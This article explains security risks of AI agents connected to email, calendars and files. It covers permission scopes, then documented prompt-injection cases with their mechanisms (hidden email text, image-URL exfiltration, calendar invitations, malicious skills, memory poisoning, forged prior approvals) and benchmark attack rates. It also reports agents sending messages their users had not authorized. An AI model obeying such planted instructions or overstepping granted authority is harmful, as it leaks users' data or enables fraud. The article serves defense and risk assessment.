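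Scopes apply only when software uses a service's programming interface, so they do not limit Claude when it falls back on a web browser or screen control. In September 2025, a month after releasing Claude's browser extension as an experiment, Anthropic reported that Claude could navigate Gmail, Google Calendar and Slack without directions for every click.

When a person logs in to Gmail in a browser, Google stores a cookie, a small piece of data that keeps the person signed in. Google then treats clicks in that browser as the person's own. An agent that controls the browser does not go through a consent screen, and no scope stops it from sending mail or deleting it permanently. Google reserves the scope for changing who else can manage a mailbox for software that a company's administrators run, but in a logged-in browser the same option is a few clicks away in Gmail's settings, although Google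 may ask for the password again.

Companies can list which sites Claude's browser extension may visit. Such a list can block Gmail entirely, but it cannot let Claude read email while preventing it from sending any. Anyone who wants that restriction has to rely on the agent's own approval settings, which Google does not enforce.

Files on the user's computer have no scopes either. If the user gives an agent a folder that OneDrive or Google Drive keeps in sync, the agent can read those cloud documents even if the user never connected the service. When the agent changes or deletes a file there, the change may sync to everyone who shares the folder. A downloads folder can also hold years of bank statements and email attachments, which an agent with access to the folder can still read after the user disconnects Gmail.

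Screen control gives an agent the broadest access, because it works with any program the user has open. That includes an unlocked password manager or a private messaging app, unless the product specifically blocks it.

### What the daily brief needs

The daily brief needs much less access than a typical setup grants.

| Account | Least access for the brief | What the usual connector can also do |
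|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Read the user's events and see when Dana is free | Create, change and delete events; invite people; respond to invitations |
| Email | Read unread messages; write the suggested replies in the chat | Read the whole mailbox; send, forward and trash messages; create filters |
| Slack | Read the Harlow channel | Read other channels; send messages; create shared documents |
| Files | None | Search, share, move and trash files, if the user has connected Google Drive |

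The services' calendar permissions come close to what the brief needs. The three Calendar scopes in Google's setup guide for its own server let an agent list calendars, read events and see when people are free. They do not let it change anything, although the guide mentions scheduling meetings.

Email is harder to limit because Gmail's scopes restrict access by type of action, not by type of message. No scope covers only this week's unread mail, or everything except messages from the bank. Anthropic says Claude retrieves only the minimum it needs, but that describes Claude's intended behavior, and Google would still allow a wider search.

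Users can, however, avoid granting permission to send. The morning brief needs only gmail.readonly if Claude writes its suggested replies in the chat and the user copies them into Gmail. This takes a little more effort each day, but no mistake or attack can then send a message through that connection. Claude's standard Gmail connector has no read-only version. On a paid plan, a user with some technical skill could instead connect Google's own Gmail server and request only the reading scope. It is easier to keep the standard connector and turn off its tools for sending, replying and forwarding, although the permission granted would still cover all three.

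With Microsoft 365, the brief needs permission to read mail and calendars, plus a few basic ones for signing in and checking Dana's availability. Anthropic's standard connector requests 38 permissions, nine of them for write tools. Its locally run connector for government customers starts with eight read-only permissions and two for signing in, and the administrator adds write permissions only for the services that need them. Even this starting set covers Teams chats, online meetings and every file the user can open, none of which the brief uses.

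## How an incoming message can redirect the agent

Permissions limit what an agent can do in an account. Within those limits, the model chooses each step based on the text in its context window, and anyone who knows the user's email address can add text to that window by sending a message.

Suppose one of the forty emails waiting for Tuesday's brief comes from a stranger. It looks like a sales pitch, but below the pitch the sender has added a request, in white text on a white background, that any AI assistant reading the mailbox forward the latest Harlow invoice to an outside address. The user would see only the pitch, but Claude would probably receive the request too, because mail tools generally pass on a message's text without its colors. A current model would usually ignore a request this crude, but attackers can write more convincing ones.

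### Why a stranger's text can work as an instruction

Most software keeps commands apart from data. If someone emails the words "delete all files", a mail program displays them. A language model receives the user's request and a stranger's email as one text, and it cannot reliably judge an instruction by where it came from, as Willison explained in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025).

Some developers wrap outside text in special markers, and AI companies train their models to give such text less authority. This makes the model less likely to act on a planted request. But the model still has to read the text to do its job, and the right wording may overcome its training. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* acknowledges that such defenses change how an agent tends to behave but don't put a hard limit on it.

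A rule against doing anything an email asks would not work either, because a useful agent has to act on some requests from outsiders. Harlow's accounts office, for example, asked for a call, and the user wanted Claude to help arrange it. The agent has to judge which requests its user would want it to act on, and an attacker will try to write one that it wrongly accepts.

Willison coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack on websites that mix visitors' input into database commands. Programmers can check database input against a strict format, but *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) points out that ordinary language has no such format. Willison also complains that people confuse prompt injection, in which the user is normally the victim, with jailbreaking, in which users try to get a model to break its maker's rules.

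### From the inbox to an action

The attack begins with instructions planted in a message, invitation or shared document. They have no effect until the agent reads them, perhaps because the user asked for a summary or a scheduled task started. If the model treats the instructions as part of its job, it writes tool calls to carry them out, such as searching for invoices and then forwarding an email. If the agent's permissions cover these actions, the mail service performs them. Data then leaves the account, or something in the account changes, such as a meeting or a mail filter.

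The attacker never needs the user's password. The theft may be hard to find in the logs afterward, because it looks like any other authorized request. Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect tool results before they reach the model, although it warns that this is imperfect.

Getting the agent to read the planted text can be hard, because an agent that searches a large mailbox loads only the best matches. Many experiments skip this step by putting the text into the context window or having the user ask about the latest email. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 standard document collections and found that ordinary malicious text never came up in response to natural questions. When a short string of words chosen to match the expected question was added, the text came up nearly every time. In one test, a user asked for a summary of emails on a common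 topic, and a single planted email led GPT-4o to leak SSH keys, which can be used to log in to servers, in more than 80% of trials.

GPT-4o is an old model, so that rate is weak evidence about current agents. An attacker still needs the agent to find the message, but the daily brief makes this much easier. Claude lists all the unread mail, so the attacker needs only a subject line that makes the message look worth opening. A task that runs whenever an email arrives is even easier to reach.

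### The lethal trifecta

In June 2025, Willison gave the name "lethal trifecta" to a combination of three abilities in an agent: reading private data, taking in untrusted content, and sending information out. If an agent has all three, an attacker can put instructions in the untrusted content that get the agent to find private data and send it to the attacker.

A mailbox alone can supply all three: old messages contain private data, strangers can write anything in new ones, and the reply and forward tools can send text to any address. Willison's example is an email asking the assistant to forward the user's password-reset messages and then delete them. An agent with only an email connector could do this.

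Turning off an agent's tools for sending messages removes the most obvious way for data to leak, but there are many others. For example, an agent can reveal the user's name by opening a web page whose address includes it, because the site's owner can see every address that visitors request.

Anthropic had tried to keep ordinary Claude chat from leaking private data by limiting which addresses Claude could open. In July 2026, a researcher, Ayush Paul, found that Claude could still follow links on pages it had already opened. He built a site with links for each letter of the alphabet and got Claude to spell out private details by opening them. According to Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, a collection of his notes, Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped Claude from following such links.

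Willison considers the ability to send data out the easiest of the three capabilities to remove. Office agents usually need to read private data, and an agent that ignored all outside text could not handle email. Companies have fixed most of the attacks he has collected by blocking the route the data took. They can do that inside their own products, but a user who combines connectors from several companies may create a new route that none of them checked.

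The trifecta describes only data theft, but an agent that can't send data out could still delete a contract, move a meeting or tell its user something false. If a planted email leads Claude to report that Harlow has new bank details, the user may send Harlow's payment to the attacker, even though Claude never contacted the attacker.

### Demonstrations against email and calendar agents

Researchers have shown attacks of this kind working against several commercial products. The table gives the main cases involving email or a calendar.

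| Target | How the text got in | Access used | Result | Fix or protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak, 2025) | Email | Reading the user's mail and files | Internal data left in the web address of an image | Microsoft changed its servers in May 2025 |
| ChatGPT Deep Research (ShadowLeak, 2025) | Email with hidden text | Reading Gmail and opening web pages | Inbox data left in a web address | OpenAI fixed it in early August 2025 |
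| Gemini (2025) | Calendar invitation | Reading the calendar and opening links | Video of the victim streamed to the attacker | Google added protections after the researchers reported the attacks |
| ChatGPT's Google connectors (2025) | Calendar invitation | Reading Calendar and Gmail | Private email leaked | Users can keep strangers' invitations off their calendars |
| ChatGPT (2026) | Attacker's prompt or shared conversation | Reading Gmail and running code | Email data reached another ChatGPT account | OpenAI closed the route |
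| Manus (2026) | Email | Reading Gmail and running code | Manus ran a stranger's code | Manus patched the flaw |

EchoLeak is the best-documented attack of this kind. Researchers at Aim Security developed it in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. Their email read like a business request to the employee who received it, so Microsoft's filter for injected instructions let it through. The email stayed in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot a question that led Copilot to retrieve it along with internal documents.

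Copilot could not send email on its own, so the planted text had it add an image to its answer, with confidential details written into the image's web address. The app would automatically try to load the image, which would send the details to the attacker. Microsoft had protections against this too. One removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed links written in a less common format. Another blocked images from unknown sites, so the researchers sent the request through a Microsoft Teams service that the app trusted. Reddy and Gujral add that the email told Copilot not to mention it, so the employee would have noticed a broken image at most.

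Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US government's vulnerability database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft found no sign that anyone had used it against customers. A February 2024 attack on Copilot worked similarly, but the user had to click a link to release the data. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024, according to *Trust No AI* (2024). EchoLeak needed no click, and removing permission to send email would not have stopped it, because Copilot did not have that permission.

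In ShadowLeak, the agent itself opened the attacker's web address. Because the request came from OpenAI's servers, the user's employer might have found no trace of it on its own computers or network.

### Calendar invitations

Many calendars add an invitation before the recipient accepts it, so an attacker can put text in front of an agent without the user opening anything. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) estimates that the attacks on Gemini required the victim's email address, a laptop and less than a day of preparation. The victim also had to ask Gemini for something routine, such as reading out new email. The same attacks could start from an email or a shared Google document.

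In one demonstration, the text in the invitation made Gemini wait until the user typed a common phrase such as "thank you" and then open a link to a video call. The delay would make it harder for the victim to connect the call with the invitation. Because the event stays on the calendar, Gemini may load the text again whenever the user asks about upcoming meetings, although *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) notes that this is not guaranteed.

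A month later, the security researcher Eito Miyamura posted a similar attack in which a calendar invitation led ChatGPT to search the user's Gmail and leak what it found. OpenAI had recently let ChatGPT consult connected Google accounts automatically, so a question about the day's schedule could load the invitation. Tom's Hardware's *Compromised Google Calendar invites can hijack ChatGPT’s Gmail connector and leak emails* mentioned no fix from OpenAI. It advised users to change a Google Calendar setting so that invitations appear only if they come from known senders or the user has accepted them. This setting blocks invitations from strangers but does not help if the attacker has taken over a colleague's account.

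### Cases from 2026

When the security company Salt Labs tested the Gmail connection of Manus, a general-purpose agent, Manus recognized a simple hidden instruction and warned the user. But the researchers saw that it had begun to follow the instruction before a safety check interrupted it. They then sent a small test program in an unusual encoding. Manus ran the program while decoding the text and warned the user only after the program had run, according to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*. The article also cites a report by the security company Menlo, in which 36% of consumers had given agents access to their email and 27% to their calendars.

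Check Point's attack on ChatGPT used a route that OpenAI had overlooked inside its own systems. ChatGPT runs code for each account in a separate environment without direct internet access, but all of them could reach one internal service for installing software. Any environment could leave text there for the others to read. The attacker left instructions there and got the victim to use a prompt or shared conversation that made ChatGPT look for those instructions. ChatGPT then read the victim's Gmail and left the data in the same service while answering the victim's question as usual, as TechRadar described in *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*.

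In May, Willison noted a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, a separate product from Anthropic's. The agent could email the user's own inbox without approval, and the message could contain images from outside sites. Opening it could send data to those sites, including links for downloading the user's OneDrive files without a sign-in.

An attacker may also be able to command an agent through ordinary software. In July, Manifold Security showed that another extension in the user's browser could make Claude for Chrome read Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. Claude's extension started certain built-in tasks on a click without checking that the user had made it, so the other extension could fake the click with six lines of code. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reported that the reading happened silently if the user had turned on "Act without asking" mode. Training the model to resist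 prompt injection would not have reduced the risk, because the attack used no planted text.

### What attackers have actually tried

All the cases so far are demonstrations by researchers. Evidence of criminals using the same methods is newer and thinner.

In July 2026, the email security company Proofpoint reported that sellers on closed criminal forums were offering tools that generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions for AI agents. Prices started at about $150 a month. One sample invitation asked the agent to upload data and then delete the instruction. Some of the products may not work. Proofpoint doubted that an agent would process the text in one of the PDFs as intended. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* also says the vast majority of reports about prompt injection still come from research, and suggests criminals have little reason to change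 methods while tricking people works so well.

Attempts against real users have since turned up. On October 7, Barracuda, another email security company, described a phishing campaign that targeted both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. The email carried a password-protected attachment for the person to open, and hidden text that could make the assistant's summary present the message as legitimate or urgent. This attack doesn't require an assistant with permission to send or change anything, only one that reads mail and a user who trusts its summaries. Barracuda also described an invoice email whose hidden text had the assistant add a false priority task to change a supplier's payment details. The company did not say how widespread the campaign was, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*.

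Websites carry such text too. In July, the security company Zscaler found pages with hidden instructions meant to get AI agents to make cryptocurrency payments (Mascellino, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*).

In the most detailed case, Forever Security found a planted instruction file called AGENTS.md on a customer's computer in October. Programmers use files with that name to give a coding agent guidance about a project. This one was written to make Codex install a malicious software package, but Forever's software stopped it first. Nobody knows how the file got there, but a website can save one to the Downloads folder without the user's approval.

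Someone who has never heard of AGENTS.md could run into this by asking Codex to tidy the Downloads folder. Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in a trusted folder, but Downloads becomes trusted once the user has worked there. In Forever's tests, most of which used a harmless substitute for the attacker's program, Codex ran the program in more than 90% of attempts. It also changed settings that apply to every later Codex session on the computer. Claude Code was harder to manipulate, but with a different file the researchers wrote, it redirected its traffic to their server about half the time, which exposed the user's login token, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026).

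Email security providers also reported a sharp rise in malicious calendar invitations in October. As the title of Zorz's *Quarantined, but still on your calendar* (2026) indicates, an event can stay on the calendar even after a filter has quarantined the email that brought it. These invitations target people, but an agent that reads the calendar could still read the event.

The companies behind most of these findings sell protection against such attacks, so they have a reason to stress the danger. But successful thefts may go unnoticed. The victim of ShadowLeak or Check Point's attack would have seen a normal answer, and the logs might have contained only authorized requests. The small number of known cases is therefore weak evidence that the attacks are rare.

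### Skills from strangers

When a user installs a skill, the agent is supposed to follow the instructions in it. Telling the model to ignore commands in outside text therefore doesn't protect against a malicious skill. An attacker needs to include only one bad instruction among many useful ones.

In *SKILL-INJECT*, Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) tested how coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, handle such skills. They added 71 instructions to 23 skills for work such as editing documents and processing payments. An agent should never follow 30 of these instructions, such as one to encrypt the user's files and delete the originals. The harm from the other 41 depends on the situation. The researchers then gave the agents ordinary tasks that used the skills, in 202 combinations of task and attack.

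In one example, a skill for making presentations includes an instruction to back up each edited file to a central server. A company might well want that, but if the server belongs to the skill's author, every presentation goes to a stranger. The researchers gave the agents security policies to establish which instructions were allowed. One version approved the backup, and another prohibited sending files to unapproved destinations.

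Attacks succeeded up to 80% of the time. The researchers also tried each of the plainly harmful instructions five times, varying the skill, the task and the position of the line. For most models, more than half of these instructions succeeded at least once. The tests date from February 2026, and newer models may do better. But the presentation example would still be difficult for a better model if nobody had told it which servers the company uses.

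An agent first sees only a skill's name and short description, and loads the full text when a task seems to call for it. A malicious skill can therefore go unused for weeks. Users could read the file before installing it, but few are likely to check a long document line by line, and someone without technical training may not recognize what a command does.

### False facts in the agent's memory

Many agents keep notes between conversations, such as the user's preferences, contacts and unfinished work. If an attacker gets a false statement into those notes, the agent may later treat it as something it learned from the user. For example, a planted email might lead the agent to record that Harlow has moved to a new bank. Two weeks later, when the user asks for a payment form, the agent could fill in the attacker's account number, and the email that caused the mistake may no longer be in its context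 window.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, tested how well an attacker could plant a false fact or preference in an agent's memory with a single email. They built 108 test cases around a real mail server. In each case, the agent processed a mailbox containing ordinary messages and one from the attacker. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent saved the false fact or preference, gave no sign of it in its reply, and later acted on it in a new session.

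The attacker could not contact the agent or try again after a failure. The researchers set up their own copy of a typical agent and used it to train a model that writes the attack emails. In 56 cases not used in training, the attack succeeded 87.5% of the time against OpenClaw running GPT-5.4 and 71.4% of the time against an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code software and running Sonnet 4.6. It also worked against other agents and several defenses.

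These agents ran models from earlier in the year. The researchers assumed that users neither watched the individual tool calls nor checked the stored notes, which seems realistic for office workers. Some agents keep their memory in files that a user could open, but others store it in databases that are hard to inspect. When the agent works in the background, the user may not see a reply at all.

Anthropic expects the problem to grow as agents keep more information between sessions. If an email plants an instruction in a memory file or in the saved state of a scheduled task, the instruction loads again each time the agent starts, even after the email is deleted.

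### When the user delivers the attack

In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tested the company's own staff by emailing an employee a ready-made prompt and asking them to run it, as colleagues often do. The employee pasted it into Claude Code. Most of the prompt was routine setup work, but one step was to read a file of login credentials for Amazon's cloud service and send its contents to an outside address. Anthropic then ran the same prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials in 24 of them.

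Defenses that look for text from strangers had little to detect, because the instructions came from the user. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. The company concluded that only limits on which files Claude could open and where it could send data would have stopped the theft. Office workers face the same risk when they copy a prompt from a newsletter, an online forum or a colleague's message, especially if the prompt is long and they only skim it.

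Anthropic's staff later shared the working prompt on the company's Slack. Someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack, so the discussion had exposed those agents to the attack. The team added a unique string to the thread so that it would notice if an agent picked up any of the text.

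## How often prompt injection succeeds and whether it can be stopped

In standard tests, the newest Claude and Gemini models reject the great majority of planted instructions. Attackers succeed much more often when they can practice on the same task, or when they plant a believable claim that the user has already given permission.

### How researchers measure resistance

Researchers test for prompt injection by giving an agent an ordinary job, such as summarizing unread mail, and hiding an attacker's instruction in something the agent will read. The instruction has a goal that software can check, such as forwarding an invoice to a certain address. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach the goal. Careful researchers also count how often the agent still finishes the user's job.

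How often prompt injection succeeds depends on how many tries the attacker gets and whether the attacker learns from failures. A success rate "within 15 attempts" is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts works. In a fixed test, researchers replay a stored list of attacks, while an adaptive attacker sees how the agent reacted and rewrites the message. A model can do well on a fixed list and still be vulnerable to new attacks, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1.

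AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark from 2024, tests agents on everyday tasks with attacks planted in the results of tool calls. The attacks mostly rely on explicit commands. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) describes two later tests that go further. LLMail-Inject collects attack emails that people wrote and refined in a public contest. ConVerse hides harmful requests in long conversations between agents, and privacy violations occurred in up to 88% of cases.

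Several AI companies now have their models tested on attacks from Gray Swan, a security company that runs public hacking contests. In one contest, 464 people launched more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models while trying to keep the user from noticing. Dziemian (2026) reported in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that every model failed at least once. The full paper, by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), has co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so companies that build the models also helped shape the test. Gray Swan chose 1,804 attacks from such contests, all of which worked on several models, and built a benchmark of 37 scenarios around them.

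### Results for current models

In May 2026, Anthropic reported that single attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark. After 100 adaptive attempts, the rate was 5 to 6%. The September figures below come from Anthropic's report on Fable 5.1. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reported the December figures, which come from Gray Swan's new public tracker.

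| Model | Published | One attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | September | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | September | – | 9.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | – | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | December | – | 2.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | December | – | 64.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | December | – | 94.3% |

The September and December figures are not directly comparable. In December the two Gemini 4 models ranked first, with Anthropic's models close behind, even though Anthropic had reported a lower rate for Fable 5.1 in September. Gray Swan updates its attacks after new contests, which probably explains the difference. Although it also does private testing for AI companies, Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for its public evaluations itself and has full control over the findings. It developed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks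 with Nvidia, whose Nemotron model did worst on prompt injection.

OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injections, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). That would be about 29 failures per 1,000 injections. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2. OpenAI's tests differ from Anthropic's. It used an internal evaluation of connectors for the earlier GPT-5.5, according to VentureBeat.

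Anthropic doesn't report attack success rates for email separately. The nearest category is tool use, where no attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded within 15 attempts. When Claude controlled a screen, the attack success rate within 15 attempts was 4.1%. An agent that reads mail through a connector may therefore be safer than one that clicks through Gmail in a browser, but another test gave different results.

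That test used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves with practice. Shade got 200 attempts at each task. It succeeded twice in 2,800 attempts when Fable 5.1 was controlling a screen. In programming tasks, a stronger version of Shade succeeded in 56.87% of attempts, and at least once on 38 of 40 tasks. With Anthropic's probes, which check tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them, the rate fell to 12.80%, but Shade still succeeded at least once on 36 of the 40 tasks.

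Anthropic calls this a very permissive test, because Gray Swan had trained the attacker on the same 40 tasks. A criminal usually doesn't know exactly how a victim has set up an agent, and each failed attempt risks detection. But office agents write and run code too, and many share a standard setup that an attacker can buy and practice on.

All of these successful attacks counted against Fable 5.1 worked on an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic passes a request to Opus 4.8 when a filter suspects that the request involves hacking, which happened to about 64% of the requests in the programming test. None of the attacks worked in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, so a filter meant to stop people from using the model for hacking had made prompt injection easier.

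### Many attempts and many agents

If each attack has a 0.1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 works is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. Anthropic measured 5 to 6% for Opus 4.7. Rounding could explain the whole gap, because a true rate of 0.06% rounds to 0.1% and gives 5.8% over 100 attempts.

Rounding the success rate for a single attempt can change the estimate for repeated attempts. Five attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 7,124 runs, a rate of 0.07%. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 0.7% within 10 attempts and 1.0% within 15, which are the figures Anthropic reported. Starting from the rounded rate of 0.1% would give 1.5% within 15.

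Another possible reason is that some tasks are much easier to attack than others. Suppose 7% of tasks are vulnerable and one attack in 70 works on those. The average success rate for a single attempt is again 0.1%, but after 100 attempts on each task the attacker has succeeded on only about 5.3% of all tasks, because attacks never work on the other 93%.

Earlier results for Claude Opus 4.6 fit this pattern. When it controlled a screen without extra safeguards, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, according to VentureBeat. Within 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6%. If the attempts had been independent, at least one would almost certainly have succeeded, so attacks on some tasks apparently failed every time. A user cannot tell from an average whether their own setup is one of the weak ones.

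An attacker who learns from failed attempts should succeed more often than if each attempt were independent. The Opus 4.7 result shows no sign of this, but the published figures are too coarse to rule it out.

Suppose 10,000 agents each read one hostile message a day. At a success rate of 0.1%, 10 attacks would be expected to succeed each day, or 3,650 a year. The daily figure would be 7 at Fable 5.1's unrounded rate and 40 at Opus 5's 0.4%. If the attempts were independent, a person whose agent read one such message a day would have about a 31% chance of at least one successful attack in a year at the 0.1% rate.

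The expected number of thefts across the 10,000 agents is the same whether or not the attempts are independent, but the pattern of harm changes. If an attacker sends every agent the same email, and the agents run the same model with similar settings, the attack will tend to work on many of them or on hardly any. There could be months with no thefts and then a day with thousands.

These calculations assume that the agent opens every message, that its permissions allow the harm, and that no other safeguard prevents it. They also assume that every hostile email is as effective as the attacks Gray Swan selected. Most attackers would do worse, and hostile emails still seem to be rare. Even so, the calculations show why a rate that sounds negligible for one message can matter to a company with millions of users.

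### What changes the rates

*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) identifies nine ways prompt injections differ, and each affects which defenses can work. The examples here apply them to the daily brief.

| What varies | One version | A version that some defenses miss |
|---|---|---|
| Source | A stranger's email | An email from a colleague, whom the system trusts |
| Number of pieces | One email contains the whole instruction | An email and a shared document each contain half |
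| Visibility | The user can see the text | The mail program hides the text, but the agent receives it |
| Readability | Plain English | Encoded text that the model can decode |
| Condition | "Forward the invoice" | "Forward the invoice if the user asks to pay it" |
| Effect on the agent | Changes this task only | Saves a false rule in the agent's memory |
| Topic | Nothing to do with the user's request | Concerns the Harlow invoice the user asked about |
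| Intended effect | Makes the agent use a different tool | Changes what the agent writes, such as an account number |
| The user's task | The agent abandons the brief | The agent finishes the brief as usual |

A filter that checks each input separately could miss an instruction split between two documents. A system that restricts the actions that text from strangers can trigger would miss an instruction sent from a colleague's hijacked account. The researchers classified the attacks in nine existing benchmarks and found that 13% of possible pairings of these features appeared in none of them. They also altered 40 office tasks from AgentDojo, and some attacks succeeded in the new versions after failing in the originals.

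Where the injected text enters can matter as much as its wording. Wang (2026), in *Kill-Chain Canaries*, tracked planted text through 950 agent runs. A DeepSeek model always carried out the instruction when it arrived in tool results but never when it arrived through the agent's memory, so a test of the memory route alone would have made the model look safe.

Large numbers of test attacks can also be misleading. Researchers in Canada, China and Sweden trained two versions of a small model to resist attacks, each using attacks from a different automated tool. The tool that found more working attacks, 7,132 against 4,282, produced the weaker defense. In the worst case, new attacks hijacked that version in 19 of 40 difficult tasks and the other in 11, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* (2026). The researchers think the tools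 kept rewording a few tricks. The test was small, but the same pattern appeared in three of their four setups.

### When the attack is a false claim of permission

Contextual integrity is a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. It holds that a flow of information is proper if it fits the norms of its setting. Sending Harlow's invoice to Harlow is fine, for example, and sending the same file to Harlow's competitor is not. The norms have five parameters:

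- the sender, who starts the flow;
- the receiver, who gets the information;
- the subject, whom the information concerns;
- the information type;
- the transmission principle, the condition that permits the flow, such as the user's consent.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the theory to an agent's actions. They describe a prompt injection as giving the agent a false value for one of the parameters. For example, an email might falsely claim that the user has already approved a reply, which would make the reply appropriate if it were true. The email does not need to contain anything that looks like a command.

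Researchers built 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in a single clause. In one pair, about a supplier contract, one email claimed that company policy had "pre-authorized" the user's assistant to send acknowledgments, while the other said that an automated reply would be fine. The researchers tested whether two versions of Prompt Guard, Meta's detector for injected instructions, could distinguish the false claims from the neutral emails. They measured this by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless email. Guessing gives 0.5, and the detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59.

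This test is hard for a detector, and perhaps unfair, because the detector was given only the email, which doesn't show whether the company really has such a policy. But many email filters work under the same limitation.

Training against injections made matters worse in one case. When the user had asked only for a summary, a Llama model replied to 54.0% of the emails with false claims, while SecAlign, a version trained to resist prompt injection, replied to 88.2%. Both are weaker than current commercial models, so the result is weak evidence of how Claude or GPT would behave.

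The researchers then tested an email assistant running Claude Sonnet 4.6. Another copy of the model wrote the attacks and revised them after each failure, with up to 45 emails for each of 150 scenarios. The ordinary emails from the earlier dataset had made the assistant send a reply in 0.67% of cases. The revised attacks succeeded in 96.7%, and the first email worked in 61.4%. The most effective trick was to forge an earlier message from the user and quote it lower in the thread, so that the assistant treated the forged permission as the user's own words. The same emails worked on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases and on Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6%.

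Several features of the test helped the attacker. The attacking model had the assistant's instructions and advice on forging quoted messages. The assistant had instructions to send appropriate emails directly, without preparing a draft or asking the user. An attack counted as successful if the assistant sent any email, even a harmless acknowledgment. The 96.7% therefore measures how easily an attacker could fake permission, and stealing private data might be harder.

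Newer models have not clearly solved the problem. Anthropic found in September that Claude Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, was somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorization that it couldn't verify.

Even without an attacker, an agent can treat permission for one request as permission for another. In 100 further scenarios, a colleague's email asked for something the user had authorized, such as updating a tracker, and also for a message to an outside contact, which the user had not authorized. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent the outside message in 6 scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34 and GPT-5.2 in 65. When the user had added a sentence saying that messages to outsiders needed their approval, Claude and GPT-5.4 never made this mistake, and GPT-5.2 made it 12 times.

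The models also did better after seeing examples of legitimate requests. Without the examples, Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9% of requests that went beyond the kind of work the user had handed over, and this fell to 7.0% with them. The other two models improved much less, and their rates fell only to about 24%.

### Whether checking defeats the impossibility argument

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without also blocking some proper requests. Suppose an email says that the finance director has approved a refund, which could be true or an attacker's invention. If everything the agent can see is identical in both cases, it must issue the refund with the same probability, p, in both. It therefore helps the attacker with probability p when the claim is false, and blocks the real refund with probability 1 − p when the claim is true. These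 probabilities add up to 1, so reducing one error increases the other, however capable the model is.

The mathematics is simple and correct, but the conclusion depends on the agent seeing exactly the same thing in both cases. If the agent asks the finance director through a separate channel and gets a reliable answer, the cases no longer look the same and the argument doesn't apply, as the researchers acknowledge. They also make a broader claim that attackers can invent endless false contexts and that each kind of check covers only some of them, which seems plausible but isn't proved by the theorem.

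Some checks would require nothing from the user. An agent that finds a quoted message attributed to its user could search the Sent folder for the original. The assistant in the 96.7% experiment couldn't do this because its only tool was for sending mail. A search would expose many forged quotes, but it wouldn't find an approval the user had given by phone, so the agent would still have to ask in that case.

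Asking whether each approval is real takes time. Suppose an office receives 1,000 emails a year that claim prior approval, and 10 of those claims are false. An agent that trusts them all helps 10 attackers, and one that refuses them all holds up 990 proper requests. Asking about every email, at a minute each, would take almost 17 hours. Asking only about the 50 that involve payments or confidential files would take 50 minutes. Some false claims would still get through, but only where they could do less damage.

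The separate channel must also be one the attacker doesn't control. A reply to the suspicious email proves nothing, and a Slack message is little better if the attacker has taken over the director's Slack account. Companies already face this problem with human staff, who can't tell a real approval from a good forgery by reading it. Many require a phone call to a known number before anyone changes a supplier's bank details. The same rule could work for agents, but it would remove some of the autonomy that makes them attractive.

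### The case that layered defenses are enough

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, wrote after the release of Opus 5 that layered defenses bring the success rate down to "~0", as ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* reported. These layers are the model's own training, the probes, and Auto mode's check on the agent's actions, and an attacker has to get past all of them with the same message. If the layers failed independently, a model that stopped 97% of attacks and a check that caught 90% of the rest would let through 0.3%.

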